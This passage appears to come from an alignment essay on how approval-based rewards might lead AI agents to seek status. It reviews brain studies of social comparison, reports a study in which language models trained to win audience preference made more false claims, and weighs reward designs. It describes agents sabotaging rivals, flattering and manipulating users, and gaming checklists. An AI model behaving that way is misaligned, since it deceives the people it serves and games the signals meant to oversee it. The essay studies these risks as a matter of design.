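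Fliessbach, Phillipps and colleagues (2012), in *Neural responses to advantageous and disadvantageous inequity*, added women to the experiment, for a total of 64 people. Half of these seem to have been the original men, so the study was more an extension than an independent replication. The researchers compared trials in which both partners answered correctly and the participant earned €60, while the other person earned €30, €60 or €120. The participant's ventral striatum responded less when the partner earned €120 than when both earned €60. It responded slightly more when the partner earned €30 than when pay was equal, but this difference was not significant.

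Some months later, participants rated these outcomes from −5 to 5. On average they gave 4.0 to equal pay, 3.5 to earning more than the partner and 1.3 to earning less. As in Anderson and Hildreth's experiment, falling behind seems to matter more than getting ahead. A rule that only penalised an agent for being behind would be safer than the full relative rule, because the agent with the most approval would gain nothing by lowering its rivals' approval. But the agents behind could still reduce their penalty by lowering the leader's approval.

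The fall in activity may also be a reaction to unfairness, since the two people did equally well and should have earned the same. Fliessbach and colleagues point out that earning more than the partner is also unfair but did not weaken the response. They suggest that a concern for status explains the difference, but people may mind unfairness more when they are the ones who earn less.

Later research gives broad but imperfect support for the effect of comparison. In *Medial prefrontal cortex and striatum mediate the influence of social comparison*, the striatum was more active when people won more than someone else in a lottery than when they won alone. *Upward and downward comparisons across monetary and status domains* (Yaple and Yu, 2020) combined 39 brain-imaging studies of money, with 1,231 participants, and 23 studies of status, with 572 participants. Being better off than someone else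 was associated with activity in the striatum in both sets. However, 22 of the money studies used the ultimatum game, in which a person who receives a smaller share than the other player also receives less money, so they do not separate the effect of comparison from the effect of the money itself.

Fliessbach and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tricomi and others with the opposite result. The researchers first made some participants better off than others, and the striatum of those participants responded less when they gained still more. Starting out ahead may make people pay more attention to fairness.

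Few of these experiments involve approval. In the 19 people studied in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), gaining a good reputation activated parts of the striatum that money also activated. This suggests that approval is rewarding, but it doesn't show whether the reward depends on how much approval others get. In *Blend in or stand out*, advisers competed for a client, and their ventral striatum was more active both when the client chose them and when they proved more accurate than their rival. Being chosen is a sign of approval, but it also means beating the rival. A clearer test would tell people how much approval they and someone else had received, and vary only the other person's amount.

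The best evidence that the absolute and relative parts of a reward can be separated comes from monkeys. In *Chemogenetic dissection of a prefrontal-hypothalamic circuit for socially subjective reward valuation* (2023), Noritake, Ninomiya and colleagues taught two macaques that certain pictures predicted water for themselves or for a partner sitting opposite. The researchers used each monkey's licking to measure how much it valued the water it expected. When a monkey's own chance of water stayed at 20%, it licked less as its partner's chance rose from 25% to 75%.

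The researchers then temporarily silenced the nerve cells connecting the medial prefrontal cortex to the lateral hypothalamus. One monkey stopped reacting to its partner's chances of a reward and the other reacted less, but both still licked more as their own chances rose. This is a single dissociation, and it involves the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find the circuits for human social motives. But the effects were small, and the reward was water rather than approval. If approval works similarly in people, a designer could copy the response to one's own approval and leave out the comparison with others.

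### How the absolute rule can still produce status-seeking

Even if programmers removed the comparison from the reward, an agent could still have reason to compete when people's attention is scarce. Suppose a manager has 60 minutes a day to read reports from three agents. She divides the time according to how interesting each agent seems, and an agent gets one point of approval for each minute she spends on its report. If all three seem equally interesting, each gets 20 points. If one agent makes a rival seem half as interesting, its own reward rises to

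60 × 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.5) = 24.

The agent gains four points by damaging a rival, although its reward depends only on the approval it receives. It may learn to care about its rank as a means of getting attention and, if Byrnes is right about learned desires, come to want rank for its own sake. People who start with only a wish for approval could come to want rank in the same way.

The manager could give each agent a fixed 20 minutes, which would remove the incentive. This is easy to arrange during training, but harder once customers can choose which agent to use.

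An agent can also come to seek status if its appetite for approval has no limit. Suppose an honest assistant earns 4 points of approval from each of 1,000 users, while a flattering assistant earns 5 points from each of 3,000 because pleased users recommend it to their friends. The totals are 4,000 and 15,000 points, so an agent learning from the total would be drawn to flattery and fame. It would not mind if another assistant were just as famous, but that would not help the people it flattered or manipulated.

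Language models trained to please audiences show some of this effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts. A model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to write more messages like the one the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of both messages.

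Another language model checked the results for false claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
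| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention it. The percentages make the increases look larger than they are because the starting rates were low. El and Zou report that deceptive marketing rose by 14.0%, which is about three more pitches in every thousand. Their abstract pairs this rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, which came from the other training method.

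The exception was Llama on social media, where it won more contests while making fewer false claims, so winning an audience does not always require deception. The gains seem to extend to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the main comparison is with untrained models rather than models trained on randomly chosen messages, so it is unclear how much of the deception came from the audience's preferences and how much from additional training.

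In what El and Zou describe as competition, each message in training competed only with another message by the same model. The model could not gain by discrediting a rival, so it misled the audience instead. If the same audience had scored each message out of ten, it would probably have rewarded the invented claim about silicone too. Rewarding absolute rather than relative approval protects rivals from sabotage but does little to protect the people whose approval the agent wants.

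### Limiting the reward

Programmers could cap the reward for approval. If the cap were 5 points, an agent that could earn 5 honestly would gain nothing from flattery that would otherwise earn 8. Baumeister and Leary think the human need to belong has such a limit. But an agent that could honestly earn only 4 would still be tempted to flatter, and one at the cap would have no reason to improve. If honest work reached the cap 95% of the time and manipulating the judges reached it 99.9% of the time, the agent would still do better by manipulating them. The cap would also have to apply to the total reward, because an agent with a separate cap for each person could seek approval from more people.

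Another remedy is a fixed standard, such as a checklist that an answer either meets or fails, however well other agents do. Making a rival do worse would then bring no direct benefit. However, an agent may learn to satisfy the checklist's wording without doing what its writer wanted. A standard that is hard today may also be easy for a more capable agent next year. If programmers responded by raising the standard to last year's average, agents would again be judged against each other, and they could make next year easier by keeping this year's average low.

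Human judges can also unintentionally reintroduce comparison. A manager who scores reports out of ten may give an adequate one an 8 after several bad ones and a 6 after several good ones. The reward would formally be absolute, but an agent would still benefit when its rivals did badly. Programmers could reduce this by giving each agent its own judges, though those judges would bring standards from elsewhere.

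Anderson and Hildreth doubt that raising everyone's status would be enough to help people who suffer from low status. They propose making status matter less to people's well-being, for example through self-affirmation. The equivalent for a machine would be to give it other rewards, such as curiosity or sympathy, so that approval counted for less. But approval would then also restrain the machine less, and Byrnes wants that restraint to stop a sympathetic machine from imposing its idea of happiness on people.

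Programmers could instead reward the act rather than the person. Judges would approve or disapprove of a returned wallet without knowing who had returned it, so an agent could not build up admirers, and a good reputation would not earn it credit for poor work. This would remove much of the reason to seek prestige, but it would not prevent deception. El and Zou's simulated audience judged each message without knowing its author's reputation, and false claims still increased in most cases. Judges could wait until they knew the consequences, so that a buyer rated the pitch after unpacking the watch case, but some consequences would take a long time to appear, and judges would never discover others.

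If Tangney is right that guilt concerns acts, a machine that learned only from approval of its acts might acquire something like guilt but nothing like pride or shame about itself. Byrnes thinks his own honesty depends mainly on wanting to be an honest person. If that is true of people generally, a designer who rewarded only approval of acts, to prevent prestige-seeking, would lose one of the better reasons to expect good behaviour when nobody is watching.
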